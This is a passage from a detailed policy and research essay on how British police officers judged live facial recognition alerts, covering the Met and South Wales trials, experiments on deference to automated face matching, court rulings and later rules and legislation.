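Fussey and colleagues wrote that the higher the police set the threshold, the more the algorithm becomes the decision-maker. On the second day in Soho, a threshold of 0.60 would have discarded eight of the nine pairs of faces before any operator saw them. People would still have been responsible for that result, but discretion would have moved from an operator judging one face at a time to a planner setting the threshold in advance for everyone who walked past.

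Filtering matches with a preset threshold is not necessarily worse than leaving them to an operator, because a planner has time to think and to record the reasons for the choice, which an operator does not have while someone is walking away. But nobody reviews the matches that the software discards, and the effects of a poor threshold are repeated all day.

Operators and street officers could then disagree with the software, with the person sitting next to them or with colleagues outside, as they did in Romford. Fussey and colleagues concluded that the technology "simultaneously expands and constrains" police discretion. An officer can stop someone who would otherwise have passed unnoticed, but the software and the watchlist determine which people the officer is alerted to.

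The Court of Appeal had already criticised the freedom South Wales Police had to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Fussey and colleagues thought the judges had missed the choices officers made afterwards, above all whether to believe an alert.

This account is persuasive as a description but would be hard to disprove, because almost any police decision fits under one of the three headings. It also doesn't rank the choices by importance. At the Champions League, the threshold probably mattered more than anything the operators did, whereas in Romford much of the outcome depended on the officers with handhelds.

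### Why they called it "assisted"

In the joint paper, Fussey and colleagues made the Cardiff team's term "assisted" part of a wider argument against the idea that the algorithm decides by itself. They thought that press and political commentary encouraged this idea and that the companies selling the systems promoted it.

Earlier researchers had found a gap between the law as written and the law as officers applied it. Fussey and colleagues saw a similar gap between the software's suggestions and what the police did about them. The algorithm guides officers, but the police choose its settings and decide how to respond.

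However, the word "assisted" in the name implies that the officer leads and the software helps. The researchers themselves say that the software makes a suggestion first and the officer then responds. An officer who can only accept or reject suggestions has less control than that.

In his 2025 chapter, Fussey was warier of relying on human review. He wrote that people rarely have the ability or motivation to examine complex AI objectively, and that their review can become a "Potemkin façade of regulation". This is consistent with the earlier paper, since an officer can make the final decision and still make it badly. But a force could easily use the word "assisted" to reassure the public about a review that nobody has tested.

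### What is new about this suspicion

Police officers have always looked out for known faces. Davies and colleagues wrote that officers regard recognising past offenders as fundamental to good street policing. Fussey and colleagues accepted this and cited research on neighbourhood officers who gained standing because they could identify gang members on sight. They also acknowledged that recognising someone could already count towards the grounds for a stop and search. They described bureaucratic suspicion as "reinvented", which is a more modest claim than saying the technology created it.

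An officer who recognises a local burglar often knows other things about him, such as where he lives, whom he spends time with and whether his last case is over. The software supplies only a likeness and a record, and in two of the eight correct matches in London the record was out of date. The two also differ in scale, since no officer could memorise 2,000 faces and check them against everyone in Leicester Square.

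The two studies can show that suspicion came from a new source, but not that it became less reliable, because neither team measured how often officers on ordinary patrol were wrong about a face. Officers also mistake strangers for people they know, and these mistakes usually leave no record when the officers don't act on them. The software saved its alerts, so researchers could count many of its errors.

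A radioed description is harder to distinguish from an alert. When a colleague radios that a man in a red coat has robbed a shop, the officer who stops him is also acting on a suspicion that began with someone else, and the suspicion concerns a specific offence. Fussey responds that suspicion has traditionally come from people or procedures that someone could question, at least in theory. The officer can ask the colleague how good a view they had, but there is no comparable way to find out why the algorithm paired two faces.

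This is only partly convincing. Operators cannot examine how the algorithm reached its result, but they can look at both pictures, which an officer with only a radio cannot do.

When a colleague radios a description, it is of someone connected to an event that has just happened nearby, so the time and place narrow the search. Live facial recognition software compares thousands of passers-by with hundreds or thousands of watchlist records. Usually only a resemblance connects the person it flags to the offence on the screen, and with so many comparisons, some strangers will look alike by chance. An alert differs less from a wanted man's photograph that a sergeant hands out at a morning briefing. The main differences are the number of faces compared and that, with the photograph, an officer makes the first recognition.

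Fussey also argued that LFR reverses the usual order of surveillance. Police normally need some suspicion before they watch a person, whereas LFR scans everyone first. In written evidence to the Lords in 2021, he, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens said that the technology treats everyone who passes as suspicious until the system rules them out. "Suspicious" is too strong a word, because nobody in the van suspects the thousands of people who pass without an alert. Officers begin to suspect a person when the system produces an alert.

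People who tried to avoid the cameras could become suspects without any alert. Officers at Stratford were briefed that turning back was "not an indicator of suspicion in itself". Yet Yeung and Li noted that officers in the London trials treated avoidance as grounds for suspicion, and also as a sign that the cameras were disrupting crime. They argued that people have a right to keep their faces from the cameras and that the police should not hold it against them. The drug arrests in Romford show that avoidance was not always innocent, but people also turn away because they dislike being scanned. Because there would have been nothing to avoid without the cameras, this suspicion depended on the technology even more than suspicion based on an alert did.

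Scholars disagree about whether an alert gives police legal grounds to detain or search someone. Yeung and Li think that an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion. Fussey wrote that in the UK a match "is regarded as reasonable suspicion" for a stop and search, but he may have been describing practice, while Yeung and Li were stating what they think the law requires. In *The long arm of the algorithm?*, Kotsoglou and Oswald (2020) asked whether an alert can be an "objective" ground, as the police code on searches requires, when people choose the threshold that produces it. In *Suspicion by design*, an article for the campaign group StopWatch, Dixon (2025) argued that recent policing was eroding even the existing standard.

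Some of the published disagreement is about policy. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay (2023) opposed a ban and favoured gradual regulatory changes, including national rules for watchlists. He criticised researchers who proposed radical solutions for paying too little attention to how British police used the technology and what safeguards they had. In a response to a government consultation, Gikay (2026) named Fussey and Murray among those calling for a moratorium. Their book, *Facial recognition surveillance* (2025), examines how the technology changes encounters between police and the public.

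One of Gikay's examples is a reasonable case for bureaucratic suspicion itself. At a public event in 2018, South Wales Police used LFR to identify someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before and received a suspended sentence. Nothing in Gikay's account suggests that this person had done anything wrong that day. Even so, most organisers would want to know that the person was there, and it would be odd to forbid the police from using what they knew. The example is weaker support for a list of thousands of people chosen by crime category, few of whom have such a close connection to the place.

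Gikay also stressed that both forces' later procedures put human review before any stop and let the officer on the street decide whether to approach the person. Fussey and colleagues did not deny that officers had this choice. They were concerned that officers make it after the software has singled someone out, and a written power to ignore an alert does not show how willing officers are to use it.

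## Whether officers were deferring to the software

In London, police acted on 26 of the 42 eligible alerts, and most of the resulting stops were mistakes. Fussey and colleagues interpreted this as a tendency among officers to agree with, or "cede discretion to", the algorithm. They called deference "largely habitual" but also considered some officers' scepticism important.

An officer defers to the software if he accepts a match because the software suggested it, when he would have rejected the same two faces on his own. Officers can also act on a wrong match without deferring to it. One might compare the faces carefully and mistake a strong resemblance for a match. Another might doubt the match but think a quick identity check will settle it. All three officers would stop the wrong person, and the researchers would log each stop the same way.

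The overall acceptance rate doesn't establish whether officers were deferring to the software. Officers who always deferred would have acted on all 42 alerts, but these officers acted on 62%. During the Champions League week in Cardiff, operators accepted only 3% of more than 2,600 alerts, so police were able to reject this company's software repeatedly when it kept producing poor matches.

### Before and after the first rejection

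The order of the London alerts is more informative. Officers accepted the first seven and stopped all seven people, but only one was a correct match. From the first rejection onwards, they were more selective and more often right. The lower half of the table divides the same 42 alerts into two equal groups.

| Eligible alerts | Acted on | People stopped | Correct matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
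| First 7 | 7 (100%) | 7 | 1 (14% of stops) |
| Next 35 | 19 (54%) | 15 | 7 (47% of stops) |
| First 21 | 12 (57%) | 10 | 2 (20% of stops) |
| Last 21 | 14 (67%) | 12 | 6 (50% of stops) |

The first two rows seem to show officers learning to distrust the software. If the 16 rejections had fallen at random among the 42 alerts, the first seven alerts would all have been accepted only about one time in 40. Fussey and colleagues wrote that the rejection rate rose "slightly", which understates a change from none of the first seven alerts to 16 of the next 35.

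However, splitting the alerts at the first rejection guarantees a 100% acceptance rate before it. If the alerts are instead split into two equal groups, the rate rises over time. Much of that rise came from the street officers with handhelds in Romford, who made the decisive choice in five of the last 21 cases. Without those five, the share accepted fell from 57% to 43%. The operators in the van probably did become choosier, but most of the change came early, and it did not extend to everyone using a device.

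Claims made at officers' briefings fit this pattern. On 28 June 2018, the day of the first Stratford deployment, Fussey and Murray recorded an officer telling colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Before the second deployment, another officer called the technology "very accurate, despite misinformation". The same briefings also told officers not to treat an alert as proof of identity. Even if the 100% claim had been true, it would only have meant that the system never missed anyone on the list. Many alerts could still have been wrong, but an officer could easily have heard the claim as a reason to believe them.

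Fussey and Murray noticed less overconfidence in the technology towards the end of the trial. This timing is the best evidence of deference in the London study, because officers accepted every eligible alert at Stratford, where the claims made for the software were strongest. It isn't conclusive, since Fussey and Murray also found that the system's operators held more nuanced views than those presented in the briefings.

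The improvement in the stops themselves is weaker evidence of learning. With so few stops, chance would produce an improvement at least as large about one time in six, whichever way the alerts are divided. The software may also have been giving officers better matches, which would have led to more correct stops even if the officers had learned nothing. Six of the seven correct matches after the first rejection scored 0.61 or more, and five of those six came in Romford, after the Met had brought in apparently better cameras.

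Fussey and Murray warned that changes in how officers judged alerts coincided with changes in watchlists, sites, support teams and equipment. The published log doesn't identify the operators, so it can't show whether individual operators became more careful or were replaced by more careful ones.

More scepticism was not always better. Two of the eight confirmed matches, including one rejected in the van, were found only because an officer ignored or did not wait for a more sceptical colleague.

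### Other reasons to stop someone

Many of the faces probably did look alike, since the people the software wrongly matches tend to look similar. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites evidence that people and the algorithm find the same pairs difficult. An officer could therefore make the same mistake as the software without deferring to it.

The scores from Soho and Romford partly support resemblance as the explanation for the stops. Officers stopped six people on scores of 0.61 or more, and all six were correct matches. They stopped 11 people on lower scores, and two were correct matches. Resemblance explains the high-scoring stops well. It may also explain some of the others, but a score just above the threshold is weak evidence of resemblance, and the researchers did not publish the pictures.

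In South Wales, Davies and colleagues found that the link between scores and operators' decisions seemed to grow stronger as the system improved. If operators had simply been following the scores, the link should have been strong from the start. More likely, the new scores better matched what operators could see for themselves. But operators also became more confident in the system when the new algorithm arrived, which may have helped strengthen the link.

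If officers thought a mistaken stop did little harm, that would explain more of what happened in London. The Met told officers to make further checks after every alert, and for most people that meant showing a document. An officer could therefore use the stop to find out whether the match was right, instead of deciding that beforehand. This would explain why officers who disagreed always decided to intervene, and why the street teams were willing to act on matches that staff in the van had rejected.

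This explanation also fits the number of mistakes. The Met's standard required officers to intervene only when a match was more likely right than wrong. If they had followed it and judged the odds well, more than half of their stops should have been correct, but only 36% were. Either they overestimated how likely the matches were to be right, as deference would lead them to do, or they were willing to act on weaker matches, as they might if they gave little weight to the harm a stop can do. Neither team measured how likely officers thought a match was to be right before they acted on it.

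Fear of missing someone dangerous, such as a person on the red list in South Wales, would also make officers more willing to act on an alert. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* suggests that pressure to protect the public and knowledge of how serious a crime was could bias police super-recognisers, but notes that nobody had yet studied this risk in them. Officers in London, though, began rejecting alerts in December 2018, just when the Met narrowed its "wanted" category to violent offences. The narrower category should have made them more afraid of letting someone go, so fear doesn't explain why they began rejecting alerts, though it may have influenced individual stops.

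There was also pressure to show results. Fussey and colleagues found that people in the Met generally had faith in the technology and thought the challenge was to prove its worth to outsiders. An arrest would help with that. The trial gave officers another reason to stop people, because the evaluators could not confirm a match without an identity check. But mistaken stops were bad publicity, especially with campaigners watching, so wanting to prove the technology's worth could also have made officers more careful.

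Officers' belief that a stop does little harm seems the most useful of these explanations for the trial as a whole, though deference seems more plausible at Stratford. The two can also combine, because an officer who thinks a stop is harmless has little reason to examine the software's suggestion closely.

### The limits of 22 stops

With only 22 stops, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were correct runs from about 20% to 57%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the stops were independent of each other. A small number of officers made these decisions over six days, often with the same colleagues, watchlist and faulty radio. One alert could also affect the next. In Romford, officers at the van were too busy with one woman to deal with an alert that came a minute later.

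At the Six Nations matches in Cardiff, officers established the identity of 12 people, and seven (58%) were the wrong person, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in London. The interval for the Cardiff figure is even wider than London's, from about 32% to 81%. The Cardiff researchers did not find that officers treated doubt as a reason to stop someone, as officers in London did, but the recorded results were not clearly better. A high proportion of mistaken stops is therefore poor evidence of deference by itself, though the comparison doesn't rule out deference in London, because ten accepted Cardiff alerts had no recorded outcome.

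The officers knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them deliberate more. If so, ordinary practice was less careful than the studies suggest. But people usually behave best at first and relax as they get used to an observer, whereas the officers in London were least critical of the software at the start. The researchers may also have influenced the officers by asking about their decisions and attending the debriefings, even if they never offered advice.

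The police chose when and where to use the cameras. They picked busy places, partly to test the equipment on large numbers of people, and both forces tended to go where they believed wanted people would be. The results therefore describe how officers behaved at selected events, when the force was paying special attention to the technology, and can't be averaged into a normal rate of deference for British police.

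Fussey and colleagues argued that finding similar themes in two separate studies strengthened their conclusions. That is reasonable for the broad claim that people shaped the results, but both studies lacked a comparison group. Measuring deference requires knowing what an officer would have decided about the same two faces without the alert. Officers in the van looked at the faces because of the alert, so the observations could not show this.

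### Experiments with a computer's suggestion

Psychologists can make that comparison. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that either a computer or a human had made the decision. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the booklet, so each pair appeared with both labels.

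Without a label, volunteers wrongly matched 19% of the pairs that showed different people. This rose to 25% when the label was "same person" and fell to 17% when it was "different people". The labels made little difference to overall accuracy, because they also changed how often volunteers recognised true matches.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether a label makes people worse at telling faces apart, for instance by distracting them, or changes how much likeness they require before answering "same". They found no clear loss of ability, but volunteers required less likeness when they saw a "same" label. The effect was almost the same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human, so people may be deferring to any earlier decision, not to machines in particular.

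An alert in effect labels two faces as the same person, so the Maryland result gives an idea of how much deferring to the software could matter in London. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers stopped 14 of 30 wrongly matched people, leaving aside the four who got away. The label raised the error rate by six percentage points in Maryland, and an increase of that size would account for about two of those 14 stops. The rest would need another explanation, such as poorer pictures, closer lookalikes or a greater willingness to check. The estimate is only rough, because the Maryland volunteers worked from a booklet and had no reason to trust the labels, which were wrong half the time.

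People may defer more to a system with a good record. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes five experiments in which British adults compared 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84. A control group also did the second set without help, while others saw the system's answer first. The researchers based those answers on real software and, in most conditions, made the system about 90% to 98% accurate.

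The accurate systems helped people considerably, but on average people still did worse than the system alone. They missed its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. In one experiment, the researchers made the system wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people normally got right, but participants often failed to correct it. Resemblance can't easily explain those failures, so they are stronger evidence of deference than anything in the London log.

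The best recent test of time pressure is *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). The researchers showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered after the faces had disappeared, saw an automated system's answer and then gave a final one. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

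Hua and colleagues recorded participants' answers before and after showing them the system's suggestion, so they could observe deference directly. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79% with the system's help. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten, so having less time made them rely on the system more. The system was wrong on six pairs, which gave 774 trials where participants could adopt its error. On 138 of these (18%), a participant switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. Participants did this on a third of the error trials where they had first been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had felt certain.

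Time pressure did not clearly make people accept more of the system's errors. Their accuracy on those six pairs fell by 44% when they had two seconds to look and 31% when they had ten, but with only two errors in each condition, the difference could be chance. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, showed the expected pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant. It is therefore reasonable to think that haste made officers in the van rely more on the software, but less certain that it made them worse at catching its mistakes.

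Experiments with similarity scores have had mixed results. In the Towson University experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, random scores changed how alike the faces seemed to people but not whom they accused. Of those who picked a culprit, about a third chose the face with the highest score, about a third chose the one with the middle score and about a third chose the one with the lowest.

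*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 untrained people used a copy of the Italian police's search system. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50 faces that included it half the time. Some saw no similarity percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

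Among people who saw the faces one at a time, those told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons on average, against 27 for those who saw no percentages, but the extra checking did not make them more accurate. South Wales Police had given its operators much the same instruction, and this experiment gives little reason to think it would stop the scores from influencing them.

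### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested police operators, but professional experience might not make much difference. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers who used facial recognition in their daily work had to find a face among eight candidates chosen by software. The officers made errors on more than half of the trials, as did students.

Hua and colleagues' laboratory system was wrong on one pair in 13, whereas most of the London alerts were probably wrong. People who keep seeing a system fail probably trust it less, as one frustrated operator did in Cardiff. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate deference among officers who had already seen many false alerts. They may be a better guide to the first day at Stratford, when officers had heard that the system was excellent but had little experience of it.

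Participants also worked alone, whereas an officer might have to judge a match while the person was walking away and a colleague was already running across the square. Officers could also watch passers-by for ten hours and get one alert, and their radios could stop working. Participants' pictures usually stayed the same size, but officers' pictures could change size.

The biggest difference is that participants only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person, while a police officer had to decide whether to check by stopping someone who might be dangerous or might be a schoolboy. An officer could think the faces probably didn't match and still make the stop. To separate that choice from deference to the software, a force could show operators pairs of faces whose identities it already knew, with and without an alert, and ask them how likely a match was before asking whether they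 would intervene.

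## The rules written after the trials

In July 2018, between the two Stratford deployments of the Met's trial, the force received advice on responding to alerts from the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises City Hall. The panel found that officers checked each possible match before deciding whether to speak to someone, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018). The panel also wanted the Met to tell Londoners that police would not treat declining to be scanned as grounds for suspicion. Ivan Balhatchet, a Met commander, promised to carry out all outstanding recommendations by the end of the month. Six months later, in Romford, an officer photographed someone for hiding their face from the cameras.

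In May 2019, the panel's final report set five conditions for using the technology. One was that operators should be trained in the software's risks and know they were accountable for using it.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) recorded that the Met made LFR fully operational in January 2020, under its first set of policies. The Met described an alert as a prompt and said an officer would always decide whether to approach the person. It replaced those policies in September 2024, after accepting that some of the wording was unclear and could make the force seem more permissive about deployments than it meant to be.

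### What the Court of Appeal objected to

The first major court case was against South Wales Police. The force's cameras had scanned Ed Bridges, though officers had not stopped him, and he argued that the force had breached his right to a private life. The Divisional Court ruled against him in 2019. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

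Human rights law requires police to act "in accordance with the law" when they interfere with private life, so their rules must be clear enough that the outcome does not depend on an officer's whim. One category in the South Wales documents covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges found too uncertain and subjective. The documents also had no criteria for choosing a location.

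Neither objection concerns what officers do after an alert, which is why Fussey and colleagues thought the judges had missed an important part of police discretion. The judges did discuss human involvement elsewhere. They considered it crucial that the system deleted the data of unmatched passers-by almost instantly, before anyone could look at it. They also held that having an officer check each match was not enough to satisfy the force's duty to guard against discrimination, partly because people make mistakes in identifying faces too. That reasoning fits the evidence from the vans, but the court's remedy was for the force to investigate bias in the software, not to test its officers.

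The Met's 2024 policy addresses the court's two objections in detail. It allows cameras at crime hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. It also allows cameras on routes into a hotspot, up to about 300 metres away. The other permitted uses are protecting events or important infrastructure and looking for someone whom specific intelligence places at a location.

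These rules might not have stopped the Met from choosing the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford. The centre was almost half a mile from the area's worst hotspot, but it could have qualified as a hotspot itself, since at least a quarter of the small areas in each command area qualify.

The rules on watchlists have become clearer but not always narrower. By the end of the London trial, the Met had limited its "wanted" category to violent offences. A hotspot list can now include people suspected of theft, drug or immigration offences, if those offences are a problem in the area. Most categories require a warrant, a court order or reasonable grounds to suspect someone of an offence, so a picture in a police database is not enough to put someone on a list. But when protecting an event, the Met can list anyone with a conviction or caution under certain terrorism laws, which is close to bureaucratic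 suspicion in its original sense.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged this policy, but the High Court upheld it in April 2026. They planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. Their case, like Bridges's, was about the purpose of deployments, the people listed and the locations. They did not challenge the rules for judging an alert or raise the equality duty, so the court did not have to decide whether human review worked.

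Holgate and Farbey pointed to the Met's chain of command, which they called "a far cry from the whim, caprice, malice or predilection" of one officer. Senior commanders must keep each deployment necessary and proportionate, and one of them can stop it at any time. Their oversight is a check on the deployment, but a commander has little chance to intervene in the few seconds between an alert and a stop.

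### National guidance and shared terms

In March 2022, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance called *Live facial recognition* (2022). The College explained in *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* that an officer reviews each alert before deciding whether to engage with the person.

The guidance also gave forces a common vocabulary, which the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology*. Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, uses terms that match the College's in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*. The policy defines adjudication as a human assessment by "an LFR engagement officer (supported, as needed, by the LFR operator)". An engagement officer is roughly equivalent to a member of the intervention team in the trials.

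Forces base their own rules on the College's guidance, although it is not legislation. Sussex Police's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedure* requires officers and staff to comply with the guidance, and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Procedure* has the same division between operators, engagement officers and engineers. The guidance also covers South Wales Police.

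The College of Policing has updated at least part of its guidance since 2022. On one updated page, *Where*, it asks forces to put signs outside the zone of recognition so that people have time "to exercise their right" not to walk into it. This supports the ethics panel's view that avoiding the cameras should not count against anyone.

### The faults of the trials and the current rules

The table compares problems from the two trials with the Met's current rules, mostly as Holgate and Farbey described them. "None described" means they mentioned no such rule, although the Met may have one in its internal procedures.

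| Problem in the trials | Current rule |
| --- | --- |
| Control room and street officers both made decisions | Engagement officers decide, with support from the operator |
| Officers set off before anyone had judged the alert | Engagement officers "will undertake an Adjudication" after an alert |
| Officers treated doubt as a reason to stop someone | A stop "must not be an automatic consequence", but engaging is "the general expectation" |
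| Colleagues disagreed about a match | None described for settling a disagreement |
| Handhelds showed matches below the threshold | None described |
| Teams stood too close to the cameras or too far away | None described |
| Many operators had little or no formal training | Operators, engagement officers and engineers must have training |
| A threshold of 0.55 produced many weak matches | The Met has used 0.64 since July 2024 |
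| The script did not require officers to explain the match or say whether the person could leave | Officers must be available to answer the public's questions; no script described |
| Logbooks left out decisions and outcomes | Logs must cover the "planning and execution" of the deployment |
| Watchlist entries were out of date | Staff create the list less than 24 hours before the deployment |

The biggest change is that the engagement officers, not the control room, now judge the match. The operator's main jobs are to keep the system working and support those officers. A leaflet that the Metropolitan Police disclosed in 2023 also told the public that "a police officer at the scene" would decide.

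The Met has therefore responded to street officers overruling the control room by letting street officers decide whether to stop someone. In Romford, officers stopped people after staff in the van had rejected the match. Under the current policy, that decision would be theirs to make. Fussey and Murray had recommended almost the opposite, that street officers watch the person until control room staff had decided.

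The Met has a reasonable case for its approach, since the officer on the street can see more than a face, and the decisions made on handhelds in Romford were no worse than the control room's. But that officer has less time and a smaller screen, and may already be walking towards the person. The change also gives up the benefit of having someone away from the crowd look at the pictures first.

The new rule still forbids some of what happened in Romford. The team that searched for the woman in the fur hood had not compared the two pictures, so today its actions would not count as adjudicating the alert. The rule depends on engagement officers having a working device, which neither force could rely on during the trials.

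#### An expectation to engage

Under the Met's policy, engagement officers should consider whether the person, the system or the surroundings might have affected the alert. Subject to this adjudication and an assessment of risk, the "general expectation" is that they will engage with the person. This written expectation is similar to the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray had criticised five years earlier.

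The written expectation depends on adjudication, while the presumption in the trial also covered alerts that nobody had finished judging. It makes sense to expect officers to speak to someone they believe is wanted, but doubtful matches are more difficult. The officer has to decide whether a match is "viable", a word Holgate and Farbey don't define. It sounds like a lower standard than the balance of probability, which the Met used in the trial. An officer who thought a match was 30% likely to be right could call it viable and follow the policy by making the stop.

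The judges also do not describe a rule for disagreements. If an operator doubts a match that an engagement officer believes, the engagement officer presumably prevails, because that officer makes the decision. If two engagement officers disagree, the general expectation may encourage them to go ahead, much as the split-vote policy did in Romford.

A government statement on the UK Parliament website sets out three decisions for the officer to make in order: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to engage with the person, and what action to take. This sequence is useful because an officer can judge an alert reasonable and still leave the person alone. In the trials, officers often treated the first two decisions as one.

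#### What an alert permits officers to do

The Met's policy is clearer that an alert should not count as "sufficient grounds by itself for arrest, search or detention". Officers should make further enquiries first. The Met sides with Yeung and Li on this question, which divided scholars.

The policy makes an exception for a "non-compliant subject". An officer who honestly believes it necessary to detain or arrest the person before making further checks may do so, but must check as soon as reasonably practicable. This could matter a great deal, because a person who has no duty to answer questions may look non-compliant to an officer who thinks they are wanted. The policy cannot give officers powers of arrest that the law does not, but it implies that some will use force or detention before they know whom they have stopped.

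The officers who took hold of the schoolboy in Romford would have struggled to justify it under these rules, since neither published account says he had resisted. The current policy also has an annex with guidance on children.

The policy requires signs, marked police vehicles or hoardings, and officers who can answer questions from the public. Holgate and Farbey describe no duty to tell people who are stopped whom the software matched them to, or that they are free to leave. In the same judgment, they discuss a power to search people for knives without suspicion. Officers using that power must explain what it is, what they are looking for and why. The Supreme Court treated those duties as part of the protection against arbitrary searches. A stop after an alert usually begins as a conversation rather than under a search power, so those duties do not apply, even though the person may not feel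 free to walk away.

#### Handhelds, positions and records

The policy now requires the system to blur the faces of people who have not triggered an alert and to delete their biometric data immediately. This should prevent officers from seeing weak matches for those people, which they could do on the handhelds in Romford. This requirement does not settle whether an officer who receives an alert can also scroll through lower-scoring matches for the same face.

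Police now treat photographing someone with a handheld device, as some officers did in Romford, as a separate technology called operator-initiated facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police has a separate policy for it and announced a six-month test with a small number of trained users. Greater Manchester's live facial recognition procedure excludes it. The separation closes a gap that existed during the trial, when an officer could go from watching for alerts to running a search on someone who had merely looked suspicious.

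The 300-metre rule in the Met's policy limits how far a deployment can be from a hotspot. It does not cover where officers stand, which may soon matter more. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the Met would put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Officers would monitor the cameras remotely, and the force would switch them on only when other officers were present. An operator in a distant control room cannot call off a stop in person, as one in a nearby van can, and would depend on a working radio or handheld device.

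The policy goes further on training than the arrangements in South Wales, where newcomers learned from whoever had used the system before. But Holgate and Farbey do not say whether the training includes comparing unfamiliar faces or requires officers to pass a test, so it's hard to tell whether the training addresses the main weakness of the 2017 course.

The Met told the court that four of 12 false alerts in 2025 had led to no engagement, so it evidently records whether officers approached the person. Its public log does not show who judged an alert, whether anybody disagreed or whether officers moved before the judgement was complete. The Essex researchers could study those things only because they were there to observe them.

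### Higher thresholds and fewer false alerts

The Met and South Wales Police tested their software with the National Physical Laboratory, which finished its report in March 2023. The laboratory ran footage from real deployments through the system in a test environment. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and about one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. If false alerts keep rising in proportion to the length of the list, the system would wrongly flag about one person in 3,300 with a list of 18,000 images at that threshold.

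Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the High Court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by gender or race. Nobody disputed this, though the parties did not refer the judges to the text of the report. The laboratory tested the software but did not measure whether officers could spot its mistakes.

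The Met had used a threshold of 0.6 since January 2020, and it kept that setting after the tests until June 2024. It moved to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. Holgate and Farbey understood from the Met's evidence that the threshold had "always been 0.6 or more". That is true of the period since 2020, but the trial deployments that the Essex team observed used 0.55.

Changes in the algorithm are harder to trace. The judges called the version in use from January 2020 NEC-3, while the Metropolitan Police's undated *Self assessment tool* names a version called M30, and neither document explains how the two are related. Better software and the higher threshold probably both contributed to the improvement since the trials, but the published settings can't show how much each contributed.

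Together, these changes have almost reversed the officer's task. Most alerts in the London trial were probably wrong, but between January and early September 2024 the Met counted only 2.1% of its alerts as false. If that count is correct, an officer who accepted every alert would have been right about 98% of the time, though the count depends partly on officers' own judgement.

If officers now review 1,000 alerts, of which 21 are wrong, and mistakenly reject 5% of the correct matches, they will let 49 people on the watchlist go. Even if they catch every wrong match, they will prevent only 21 mistaken stops. During the London trial, the same rate of mistaken rejections would have let at most one or two people go, while careful review could have prevented all 14 mistaken stops. More scepticism was therefore much easier to recommend in 2019 than it is now.

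People also tend to miss errors that are rare. At ten alerts a shift, an officer would see a false one about once every five shifts and so get little practice in recognising them. A long run of correct alerts also gives officers good reason to trust the next one. The laboratory experiments with highly accurate systems are a better guide to this situation than they were to the trials.

The remaining errors may also be harder to resolve. A higher threshold removes many weaker resemblances, including some that operators in Soho could reject at a glance, and leaves a larger share of close lookalikes. The software wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, for example, by matching him to his brother. Comparing two pictures may not be enough in such a case, and the outcome depends on how officers question the person and what proof they accept.

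### The planned law

So far, Parliament has not written rules specifically for how officers respond to alerts. The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025 and promised a response within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the response came almost nine months later. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported that the government received 1,261 submissions online and 588 by email.

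Meanwhile, the government had included the new framework in its plans for a Police Reform Bill. Digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office setting out the minimum protections they wanted in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promised a law giving police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over the work of several existing regulators. According to its accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and all systems would need independent tests for bias. Forces would be allowed to use facial recognition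 only when officers believed that wanted people might be in the area.

Most of these measures, like most of the argument in the courts, concern the software and the decision to deploy it. The announcement includes no specific measure on how officers should judge an alert. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who was reassured by "a real police officer making the final decision", which was also the case in all 14 of the mistaken London stops.

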